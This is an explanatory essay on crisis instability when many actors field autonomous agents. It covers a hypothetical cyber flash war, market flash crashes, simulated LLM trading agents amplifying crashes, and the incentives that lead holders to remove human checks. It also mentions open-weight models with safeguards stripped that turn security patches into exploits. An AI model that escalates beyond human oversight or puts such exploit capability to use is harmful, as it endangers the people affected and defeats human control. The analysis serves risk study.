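# Machine-speed conflict and crisis instability when many actors field autonomous agents

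## What crisis instability is, and what machine speed changes

Machine-speed conflict is fighting, or hostile action short of fighting, in which software acts and reacts several times before a person can understand events and intervene. It has become a practical concern because states, firms, armed groups and private individuals are starting to field autonomous agents. An autonomous agent is software, alone or controlling a machine, that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. An actor that fields such agents under its own control is a *holder*. It is an open question whether conflict becomes more likely, or harder to stop, when many holders field agents at once. Much of the vocabulary comes from Cold War work on nuclear weapons, when analysts worried mainly about two superpowers and missiles took up to half an hour to arrive.

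In a hypothetical case, two neighbouring states, Aldia and Brenna, distrust each other, and each runs its electricity grid over computer networks. A contractor in Aldia mistypes a range of addresses, and his scanning tool starts probing a control server in Brenna. An analyst in Brenna sees the alert at 9:10 a.m. and needs an hour to trace the probe to Aldia. Her superior wants to knock the scanning machine offline, but a lawyer asks whether anyone has called Aldia, and around noon someone does. The contractor stops the scan, and Brenna sends a letter of complaint.

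Now suppose each grid has a defensive agent with standing permission to disable any machine that attacks it. Brenna's agent traces the probe in two seconds and disables the scanning machine, which also carries traffic for one of Aldia's control centres. Aldia's agent logs an attack on the grid and disables three servers in Brenna. Brenna's engineers wrote rules that permit a wider choice of targets after three losses, so Brenna's agent attacks the rest of Aldia's control network, and Aldia's agent responds in kind. Forty seconds after the first probe, two cities have no power, and the analyst does not open the alert for another four minutes.

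Both agents stayed within their instructions, and no official in either capital wanted any of it. The story was constructed to show the danger of speed, and one could as easily invent an attack that only a fast defence stops before it spreads. But it isolates the effect of losing the morning that people in the first version spent tracing, arguing and telephoning. A chain of reactions like the one between the two grids is a *cascade*. It can grow when its *branching ratio*, the average number of further hostile acts that each hostile act triggers, is above one.

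### Crisis instability and the kinds of escalation

Crisis instability is a condition in which a crisis gives actors reasons to attack quickly even though all of them would prefer peace. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) quote a 1985 definition from the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research body serving Congress. It classes weapons as destabilising if they add incentives to attack in a crisis, particularly "before there is much time to collect reliable information". The concept therefore included time pressure long before software was a concern. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* defines stability as a situation in which two sides who wish to avoid war feel no pressure to strike pre-emptively. War can still happen under this definition, but only if somebody chooses it.

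The pressure to strike depends partly on the *first-strike advantage*, which is how much better off an actor is if it attacks first than if its opponent does. It also depends on how likely an enemy attack seems. The *strike threshold* is the probability of enemy attack above which attacking first looks better than waiting. In Aldia and Brenna, agents caused the crisis, but after the blackout it is the ministers in each capital who face this pressure. They do not know whether the other side has more planned. If their own ability to retaliate depends on the failing networks, they have a reason to use it tonight.

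Escalation is a separate idea. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study written to help the US Air Force manage escalation, defines it as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Escalation can happen in three ways.

- *Deliberate escalation*: an actor crosses the threshold knowingly, expecting to gain. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare.
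- *Inadvertent escalation*: an actor does something on purpose, and the other side reads it as more hostile than the actor meant. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove into North Korea, Washington dismissed the possibility that China would respond, and China sent in its army.
- *Accidental escalation*: nobody with authority intended the act at all. It may be a malfunction, a navigation error or an unauthorised attack.

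The remedies differ. Threats can deter an opponent who is weighing a deliberate step, but they are useless against one who does not realise there is a choice to make. That opponent needs information. Accidents call for reliable equipment and clear procedures. RAND adds that the remedies can conflict, since measures that deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely.

Autonomous agents make the categories harder to apply, because officials intend a rule and may never consider the particular act that follows from it. One workable distinction is to call escalation inadvertent when an agent acts within its instructions but the other side reads the act as more hostile than the holder meant, and accidental when the agent malfunctions or acts outside its instructions. By this distinction, the contractor's typing error was an accident and the trouble that followed was inadvertent.

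RAND's main example of an accident unfolded at human pace. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. After the first mistake, people made the decisions with at least a day to think, and they still escalated.

Still, wars that nobody authorised seem to be rare. Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues in *Wars are not accidents* that history provides few examples, and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US officials did not retaliate after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. This history should lower estimates of the danger from accidents alone. It is weaker evidence about machine speed, because the leaders in 1962 learned of the provocation in time to prevent a reply.

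### Approving, supervising, absent

A *human check* is a point at which a person must approve an action, or can stop it in time. Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe the possible positions of that person by reference to a "loop", and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the standard version:

- *In the loop*: the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command.
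- *On the loop*: the weapon selects targets and uses force by itself, while an operator watches and can override it.
- *Out of the loop*: the weapon does both without any human input.

These labels describe a person's position relative to the loop, but not what the person can do from that position. In *The End of the Loop*, a law article on the US Department of Defense, DiNapoli (2026) notes that people are reassured by finding their place in or on the loop. As early as 2012, Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the supervisor was effectively out of the loop.

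Simple arithmetic explains why. A veto works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{action}}$$

that is, if the operator can notice the action, understand it and get a stop command through before the action ends. Altmann and Sauer put communication delays at up to a few seconds and human deliberation at a few minutes. The whole exchange between the two grids took forty seconds, so an operator with a perfectly reliable stop button would have had nothing left to stop. Longer exchanges have a related problem. Suppose that a person needs three minutes and that the agents produce a new hostile act every two seconds. Ninety acts then go by before the first informed intervention, and the situation the operator has just understood is three minutes old.

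Requiring a person to approve each action is a stronger check than giving them a veto, because under a veto the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. But approval can also fail. Human Rights Watch cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer and proponent of lethal autonomous robots, who warned that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people might watch a machine-speed battle like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general guidance but not to intervene in real time. He was describing swarms of thousands of drones on both sides of a front, which he expects only several decades from now. But automated defences against incoming missiles, where people switch on a mode and the machine does the rest, have existed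 since at least the 1980s.

### The human-paced baseline

During the Cold War, distance gave people time to check a warning. Bombers and cruise missiles needed several hours to reach their targets, and ballistic missiles needed 10 to 30 minutes. Altmann and Sauer recount that both superpowers repeatedly received false warnings of nuclear attack, with causes ranging from sunlight reflecting off clouds to training tapes accidentally fed into the warning system. In each case people checked again and found the error.

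The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer in a bunker outside Moscow when Oko, a new Soviet satellite warning system, reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. In Scharre's account, Petrov doubted the alarm for several reasons. The system was new, and he knew that a lot of new technology did not work. An attack with five missiles made no strategic sense, since a country that meant to strike first would launch everything. He also called the early-warning radar stations, which should have been able to detect the missiles as they came over the horizon but had detected nothing. Petrov told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, though he later put the odds of a real attack at about even.

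Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though the story is often told that way. His superiors would still have had a decision to make, and they might have had doubts of their own. It is safer to say that an officer who thought the odds were even had time to consult a second source before any missile could have landed. He needed those minutes, but they probably weren't enough on their own, because he also needed somebody to call and the nerve to report a fault he could not prove.

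Petrov's false alarm is not an argument against automation itself, because better sensors, automatically checked against each other, might have exposed the error before an alarm reached his screen. Scharre himself sees a legitimate case for using AI in nuclear warning, because faster and more reliable processing could give leaders more time to decide. The danger arises when they use the saved time to respond faster instead.

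### Where speed sets the pace

A flash war is a conflict that starts or grows through reactions between automated systems before people can intervene. The term adapts "flash crash", the name for the few minutes on 6 May 2010 when automated trading helped send US share prices plunging. It was in use by April 2015, when Defense One published the essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* to coincide with United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The essay describes two countries whose cyber defences trace intrusions and hack back, each setting off the other. The incident between Aldia and Brenna follows that pattern. Stock exchanges responded to the crash by improving their *circuit breakers*, rules or devices that automatically halt activity when it passes a set limit, so that people can assess the situation. Altmann and Sauer point out that states have no authority above them to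 enforce such rules, as traders on an exchange do.

How well the analogy fits depends on whether the decision or the weapon's arrival takes longer, since both delay the damage. Suppose people need five minutes to decide and an agent needs one second. For an intercontinental missile with a flight time of 30 minutes, the agent cuts the total from 35 minutes to about 30. For a weapon that takes effect within a second, it cuts the total from about five minutes to at most two seconds.

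Decision speed limits how fast each side can act in cyber operations, with directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and in close-range fights between swarms. Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms deployed near each other in a severe crisis. The control software has a split second to respond to signs of attack, and a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could start an exchange of fire.

The case for a flash war looks weak for intercontinental missiles, because their travel time limits how fast an exchange can unfold. If enough of its own weapons will survive the strike, a government that detects incoming missiles gains little by answering in one minute instead of ten, and it gains a good deal from another sensor reading. A government that doubts its weapons will survive is under *use-it-or-lose-it pressure*, the incentive to use a capability now because the enemy may destroy, discover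 or disable it later. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats a nuclear state's confidence in its ability to retaliate as the deciding factor, with more confident states less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. This is plausible, but the article acknowledges that the evidence needed to test it empirically does not exist yet.

Conflict in a fast domain can also affect a slower one. A cyber clash at machine speed could damage part of a nuclear warning or command system, and the system's owner could wrongly see the damage as preparation for a first strike. The fear that leads someone to launch missiles could then build in much less than the half hour they take to arrive.

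### How many actors can hold capable agents

Nuclear weapons require a large state programme, but Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomy in weapons comes down to software, which is effortless to copy and easy to steal. The best available measure of how AI agents spread is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, without the developer's continuing control. Users reach closed models only through interfaces that the developer controls, so the lag indicates roughly how long only a few developers control a new capability.

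Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Its October 2025 estimate was an average of three months, so the overall gap is short but does not seem to be closing.

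*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives a more direct comparison of cyber skills. It covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A long attempt on such a network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Anthropic model.

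Whether the gap is narrowing is unclear. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, it outperformed GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the US leaders. Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the lag, since in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model on its cyber index.

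The length of a lag doesn't show how many groups hold a capability, and a group that downloads a model still needs computers to run it and the skill to direct it. But a released model can't be recalled, and AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that one such model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders use these models too. In July 2026, agents belonging to one private company, OpenAI, broke into the systems of another, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

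## What automated trading shows about runaway interaction

Financial markets are the best-documented setting in which many independent parties run programs that react to each other faster than people can follow. Exchanges time-stamp every trade, so investigators can reconstruct an accident almost second by second. These records are good for testing the idea behind a flash war, that programs can each behave acceptably and still do serious damage together. They are less useful for estimating how bad the damage would be, because trading programs are not weapons.

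### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The standard account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and share trading. Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. The shortage was clearest in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Standing offers to buy it fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

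At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in shares it owned. It set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the program sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

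Volume is a good measure of demand only if buyers mean to keep what they buy. When they do, tying sales to volume is reasonable, because a few more contracts should make little difference in heavy trading. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very large numbers of contracts and hold few of them for long. As they passed contracts on, volume rose, and the mutual fund's program responded by selling faster.

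A simplified model shows when such a loop becomes dangerous. Let $S_t$ be the number of contracts that the program sells in minute $t$, $B$ the volume that would occur without it, and $k$ the total volume that each contract generates as traders pass it on. Then

$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,(B + k S_t)$$

If $k$ is 5, the selling levels off at about 16% of $B$ instead of the 9% the owner intended. If $k$ is above about 11, the selling grows every minute and never levels off. This is an illustration, not an estimate for 2010, when $k$ would have changed from moment to moment.

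The worst of the crash took less than five minutes:

- *2:41 to 2:44 p.m.* High-frequency traders, who had built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000 of them. The E-Mini fell 3%. Other firms, which profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, so the fall spread to the stock market.
- *2:45:13 to 2:45:27.* High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Standing offers to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price fell another 1.7%.
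- *2:45:28.* An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
- *About 2:51.* The mutual fund's program finished selling.
- *3:08.* The E-Mini was almost back where it had been before the drop.

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so in the six minutes afterwards, at more than twice the earlier rate, while prices were rising. The size of the order therefore can't explain the crash by itself. Other traders were unwilling to buy at 2:45, but once they were willing, the market could absorb sales at that pace.

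Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. The systems paused as intended. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were data errors, whether the exchanges might cancel trades and leave their firms exposed, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could not keep up, and a significant number withdrew completely.

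With so few buyers left, orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a cent, and others, where sellers had disappeared, sold for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Even so, over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 prices.

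Each of those firms had the kind of human check that many people want for military systems, and the checks worked. But they all took effect at about the same time, and the people responsible prudently chose to stay out of the market, which left sellers with no buyers.

### Who or what was at fault

Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company objected that its contracts were only 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with market manipulation. Just before the crash, he had placed large sell orders that he planned to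 cancel. The futures regulator held him at least partly responsible for the imbalance between sellers and buyers.

The best evidence on the fast traders comes from Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*. They used records linking every E-Mini trade to an account to compare 6 May with the three days before it. Of the 15,422 accounts active on 6 May, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders. On the three calm days, these 16 shed about 0.5% of their combined holdings per second, a rate that halves a holding in about 140 seconds. The rate was the same on 6 May, and the way they managed their holdings did not change by a statistically significant amount while prices were collapsing.

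Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, because they tend to take the last few contracts available at the current price, which pushes the price further in the direction it is already moving. This effect lasts milliseconds on a calm day but adds to the fall when everyone is selling.

This is good evidence with two weaknesses. The data are confidential, and the researchers doubt that anyone outside will ever validate the results. The regulators' account also drew on an early version of the study, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

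The 2010 crash shows a danger of interaction as well as one firm's mistake. The firm's program was badly designed because it ignored price, and the regulators list that neglect among their lessons. But it led to a crash only because of what the other programs did, and those were behaving as they did every day.

Knight Capital's loss was more clearly the result of one firm's mistake. On 1 August 2012, this large US trading firm lost about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm traces the loss to an engineer who had failed to install new code on one of eight servers. New instructions accidentally reactivated an obsolete function still on that server. The function kept sending orders without registering that Knight had already filled the customers' orders, and the system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders. While looking for the fault,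 staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the problem to those as well.

A better test of Knight's system alone would have caught the error, since the faulty server would have misbehaved whatever other firms were doing. In escalation terms, Knight's failure resembles an accident, while the 2010 flash crash is closer to an inadvertent spiral, in which most of the programs did what their owners had told them to.

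The purest example of that involves only two programs and a biology textbook. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking more than a million dollars each for *The Making of a Fly*. He tracked the prices and worked out the rules. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first. Eisen guessed that the dearer seller did not own a copy and planned to buy the cheaper one if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Either rule is harmless against a competitor with a fixed price. Together they give

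$$P_{n+1} = 0.9983 \times 1.270589 \times P_n \approx 1.268\,P_n$$

or a rise of about 27% per round. With one round a day, a price of $100 passes $23 million in 52 days. The book peaked at $23,698,655.93 before a person stepped in. Nobody paid that, of course. The example is useful because it contains no panic, no malfunction and no great speed, only two rules whose product is greater than one.

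Most incidents are much harder to explain. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped by 0.16 percentage points and bounced back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. This was a huge move for one of the world's most heavily traded assets, and no news during those minutes explained it. Staff from five official bodies spent months studying the trading records, and their joint report of July 2015 found no single cause. A government trying to establish who started an exchange between cyber agents would probably have worse records and much less time.

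### How common such events are

Neil Johnson, Guannan Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for moves in which the price ticked in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013) reports 18,520 such moves, or about 14 per trading day across the market. It notes that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that the king is in danger. The statistical pattern of the moves changed below roughly that duration for crashes, and below a little under a second for upward spikes. Johnson and colleagues interpret this change as a transition to a market where only machines are reacting.

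The count shows that prices often moved sharply before any person could have responded, but not that programs were triggering each other's trades. Price data do not identify who traded, and a single large order that uses up a thin set of offers produces much the same price pattern as a cascade. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) studied small flash crashes in an overlapping period and attributed most of them to aggressive use of one order type, which skips the usual check for better prices on other exchanges. Gao and Mizrach, who looked at US shares from 1993 to 2011, found breakdowns in every year, including years before modern high-speed trading, and 2010 did not stand out.

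A cascade with a simpler mechanism occurred in cryptocurrency markets on 10 and 11 October 2025. Many traders in these markets buy with borrowed money and put up collateral. If the value of a position falls below a set limit, the exchange's software sells it automatically so that the lender gets its money back. Any lender would want this rule, but each sale lowers the price a little, which pushes the next borrower's position below its limit. After President Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff, prices dropped and the forced sales began. The data company CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of liquidated positions within 24 hours, affecting some 1.6 million traders. It is unclear how much of the fall the forced selling caused, since the tariff threat would have lowered prices anyway.

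### Traders that run on language models

The programs in these cases followed fairly simple rules. A language model can read the news and consider whether a price makes sense, so it might trade more steadily in a crash. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested this in two stages.

The first step was to measure how three models trade: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. Each model received the same 108 market situations three times. In each situation, it owned 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. The situations varied in the price change over the last five minutes (from −6% to +6%), whether the position was new or already down 3%, which of three companies the shares were in, and whether the news included an unsourced report that the company was under official investigation.

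Without the report, the models behaved very differently from one another. Luna never traded. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its position was already losing money.

The second stage was a simulated market for a single share with a true value of $100. It includes bargain hunters, who buy 80 shares per second for every dollar by which the price is too low. This assumption largely fixes how deep a crash can go. When somebody sells steadily at $q$ shares per second, the price settles roughly where the bargain hunters buy just as many, at a gap of

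$$d \approx \frac{q}{80}$$

To simulate a shock like the 2010 flash crash, Wang and Saxena had an outside trader sell 220,000 shares in five minutes. That rate, 733 shares per second, gives a price gap of about $9.20, which matches the 9.2% fall in their simulation runs without agents.

They then added 400 agents with 300 shares each. The agents decided once every four minutes, at staggered times, a delay taken from timing a popular open-source trading system. When the agents behaved like DeepSeek, the fall deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%, because they sold as the price dropped and their sales pushed it down further.

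The 17.3% figure holds only for DeepSeek. With Gemini's behaviour the fall was 10.8%, and with Luna's it stayed at 9.2%. The simulated agents sold with probabilities measured in the first stage rather than consulting a language model at each decision. The probabilities for each combination of price change, position and news came from nine answers. When the researchers resampled those answers, the fall ranged from 15.8% to 18.1%. The market's design matters more than this sampling error. With twice as many bargain hunters, the same shock caused a fall of 4.6% without agents and 8.6% with them. Wang and Saxena also ran a check with live model calls, but it used Luna and a fake headline, not DeepSeek and falling prices.

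In all 15 versions of the market, DeepSeek agents made the outside crash at least 3.5 percentage points deeper. The crash was also deeper when the agents decided faster, reaching 24.6% with a decision every two minutes and 35.9% with one every minute. With less time between decisions, the bargain hunters had absorbed less of the previous selling when the next wave came. This is probably the most relevant result for machine-speed conflict, because it isolates the effect of speed from the agents' aggressiveness and number.

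Fixed safety rules could be more destructive than the models. Investors often use a stop-loss, an instruction to sell automatically once a loss reaches a certain size. When every agent had a stop-loss at 3%, 400 of 450 shocks led to a price collapse of more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits. The crypto liquidations worked the same way, and the rule in Brenna that permitted a wider choice of targets after three losses was broadly similar. When agents had to stop trading at a 3% loss instead of selling, they did not deepen the crash at all.

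False information alone could also start a crash. The fake report of an investigation lowered the price by 0.1% in a market without agents. With 200 DeepSeek agents, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more agents it did so in every run, whichever model they followed. The models differed, though, in how readily they acted on false news. The researchers replayed a 2013 hoax, in which hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about these two reports, nearly always commenting that the news needed confirmation.

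Gemini's caution was less reassuring because it seems to have come from recall of the old hoax rather than an assessment of the claim. When the White House message named President Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions and often identified the hoax. When the message said "the President" instead, it sold in 96%. An attacker would naturally write a new hoax, which Gemini could not recognize from memory.

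### When many agents share a model

Human traders make different mistakes, and many of those cancel out. Agents built on the same model may all make the same one. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, develop a mathematical theory of this problem. A standard formula from statistics gives the basic idea. If $N$ agents make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two agents' errors have correlation $\rho$, then the variance of their average error is

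$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

If agents are independent, $\rho$ is zero and their errors average out in a large population. If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten agents leave 55% of the original variance and a thousand still leave 50%, because adding agents does not reduce the error they share. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only measures taken in advance, such as limiting how many institutions depend on one model, can reduce this shared error. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting the theory to real data for future work.

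The simulated market gives some support to the idea that variety among agents limits crashes. When Wang and Saxena mixed the three models, the outside crash reached 12.8% instead of 17.3%, mainly because a third of the agents now followed Luna, which does not sell on price alone. But all three models sold in response to the fake report, and the mixed population then crashed the market about as often as a uniform one. Variety among holders' agents helps against a given trigger only if some of them don't respond to it.

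### Where the comparison with war breaks down

The most obvious difference is that markets can undo much of the damage. After trading closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges cancelled every trade made at a price 60% or more away from the security's 2:40 p.m. level. No similar step can reverse the destruction of a power station. Some market losses are permanent too, since a crypto trader whose position an exchange has liquidated does not get it back when the price recovers, and some cyberattacks are partly reversible if the victim has good backups. Still, a market can keep working through thousands of small runaway events, while a single one between armed states might be a catastrophe.

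Markets also have a way of correcting themselves. When a share worth $100 sells for $90, somebody can make money by buying it, and the purchase raises the price. Bargain hunters ended the fall in 2010 once trading resumed, and the simulations always recover because their design includes such buyers. It's hard to find an equivalent in conflict. An attack on a country's grid does not create an opportunity to profit from restoring peace, and it may well create a demand for revenge. The market record is therefore too favorable a guide to how cascades in a conflict would end.

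In another respect, the comparison with markets may be too pessimistic. Much of the harm to individual shares in 2010 came from firms that withdrew, because others depended on them to buy. Escalation needs participants who act, so an agent that holds its fire when confused usually interrupts it. Doing nothing when in doubt is therefore a much better default for a weapon than for a trading firm. But those who hold the weapons may not accept it. A government that expects to lose its systems to an attack will see inaction as dangerous, and it may tell its agents to act in exactly the situations where they are least certain. The futures market in 2010 is also a partial counterexample to this contrast, because the loop there came from action, with sales causing more sales.

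Motives also differ. Most firms were trying to limit their losses, and nobody needed to ask whether the mutual fund's sale was a hostile act. A trading program reacts to a price regardless of who caused it. States do ask about intentions, which may lead them to hold back, as leaders did in 1962, or to treat a malfunction as the start of a war.

Trading programs also interact with each other millions of times a day, so unlucky combinations come up often and engineers learn from them. Rivals' military agents will presumably interact rarely. That means fewer accidents, but the first serious one may occur between systems that have never interacted before.

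The lesson that carries over to conflict is that rules that are sensible alone can be ruinous together, and that testing one system does not reveal this. That is a narrower claim than a forecast of flash wars. The fast traders of 2010 behaved the same way on the day of the crash as on the three days before it, so they would have passed any test based on those earlier days. Either bookseller could have tested its pricing program against a thousand fixed prices without finding a problem. Similarly, Brenna could test its defensive agent against every known kind of intruder and never learn that Aldia's agent treats the loss of a scanning machine as an attack on the grid.

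Finding such combinations in advance requires running the systems against each other. A single company can do that with its own agents, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, that when agents interact across organisational boundaries, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. With 20 holders there are 190 pairs to test, and changing settings or combining three agents at once would add more tests. Business partners might agree to share what they need for such a test, but rival states have good reasons to keep their agents' rules secret. An opponent who knows exactly what triggers an agent can stay just below that threshold or set the agent off deliberately.

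## Why holders remove the human check

Aldia and Brenna could have avoided the blackout by requiring a person to approve any action against the other's network. But each government had given its agent standing permission to act long before the contractor mistyped an address. A government can do this without wanting a conflict. If it expects its rival's agents to act within seconds, it may feel it has no real choice, and its rival may be reasoning the same way.

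### The delegation game

Suppose two holders must each decide whether to keep or remove the human check. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one removes it, that holder gets 4, because its agents will be faster in any clash, and the slower holder gets 1. If both remove it, neither is faster, mistakes can spread before anyone intervenes, and each gets 2. The numbers are invented, but their order is plausible.

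Removing the check is then the better choice whatever the opponent does, since it yields 4 instead of 3 if the opponent keeps the check and 2 instead of 1 if the opponent removes it. Both holders therefore remove it and get 2, although they would each have got 3 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A holder that alone removes the check also gains an advantage besides speed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, an autonomous weapon needs no radio link to an operator, which an enemy could jam or capture and which might reveal the weapon's position.

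So far the game ignores the possibility that a holder's own system misfires. Let $a$ be the expected cost of this to a holder whose opponent has kept the check, and $b$ the expected cost if the opponent has removed it. The holder's payoffs become:

| | Opponent keeps the check | Opponent removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 3 | 1 |
| **Remove** | $4 - a$ | $2 - b$ |

If $a$ is above 1, keeping the check becomes the best reply to an opponent who keeps it. If $b$ is also above 1, keeping it is always better and the problem disappears. But if $b$ is below 1, each holder wants to do whatever the other does, and the outcome turns on trust. Let $p$ be the probability that the opponent keeps its check. Keeping one's own is then better when

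$$p > \frac{1-b}{a-b}$$

With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, a holder should keep the check if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same. If $a$ rises to 2.5, a probability above one in four is enough. Mutual restraint is therefore easier when both sides think their own systems are dangerous.

It's hard to say which version is realistic. A misfire may hurt a holder less when the opponent has also removed its check, because the opponent's agents might have started a fight anyway. It may also hurt more, because those agents will respond within seconds, while a person might telephone first. If $a$ is below 1 and $b$ is above 1, each holder wants to be the only one to remove the check. Holders would struggle to trust each other in any case because, as Michael Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous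 a system is.

### The argument from a faster rival

In May 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines were still only helping people (quoted in Scharre 2018, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*). He supposed that the Terminators would decide faster, "even if they're bad" at it. Work left the question open, but it implies that if a rival delegated decisions to machines, the United States might have to do the same. It also implies that the machines' poor judgment might not stop the race, provided the benefit of speed outweighs the harm from mistakes.

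Work did not want the United States to go first. The NZ Herald reported his promise at a Washington Post event that the country would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, with one exception for things that happen faster than people can react, "like cyber or electronic warfare". He told Breaking Defense (2017) that the Pentagon's cautious testing was part of the answer, because it would establish whether machines reliably did what their operators expected. The promise and the testing do restrain the use of missiles and drones, but the exception covers the kind of exchange that blacked out Aldia and Brenna.

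Companies that sell military AI now make a more confident version of the argument. Scale AI, a US contractor, published Tadross and Jonker's *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (2026) to promote its plan for "agentic warfare", in which teams of AI agents monitor a battlefield and plan and carry out complex actions. Tadross and Jonker compare the benefit to making three chess moves for each of the opponent's. They call manual review of every piece of data a "fatal bottleneck" and want commanders to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would set goals and direct the agents' logic. They warn that China is already reorganising its forces around such systems.

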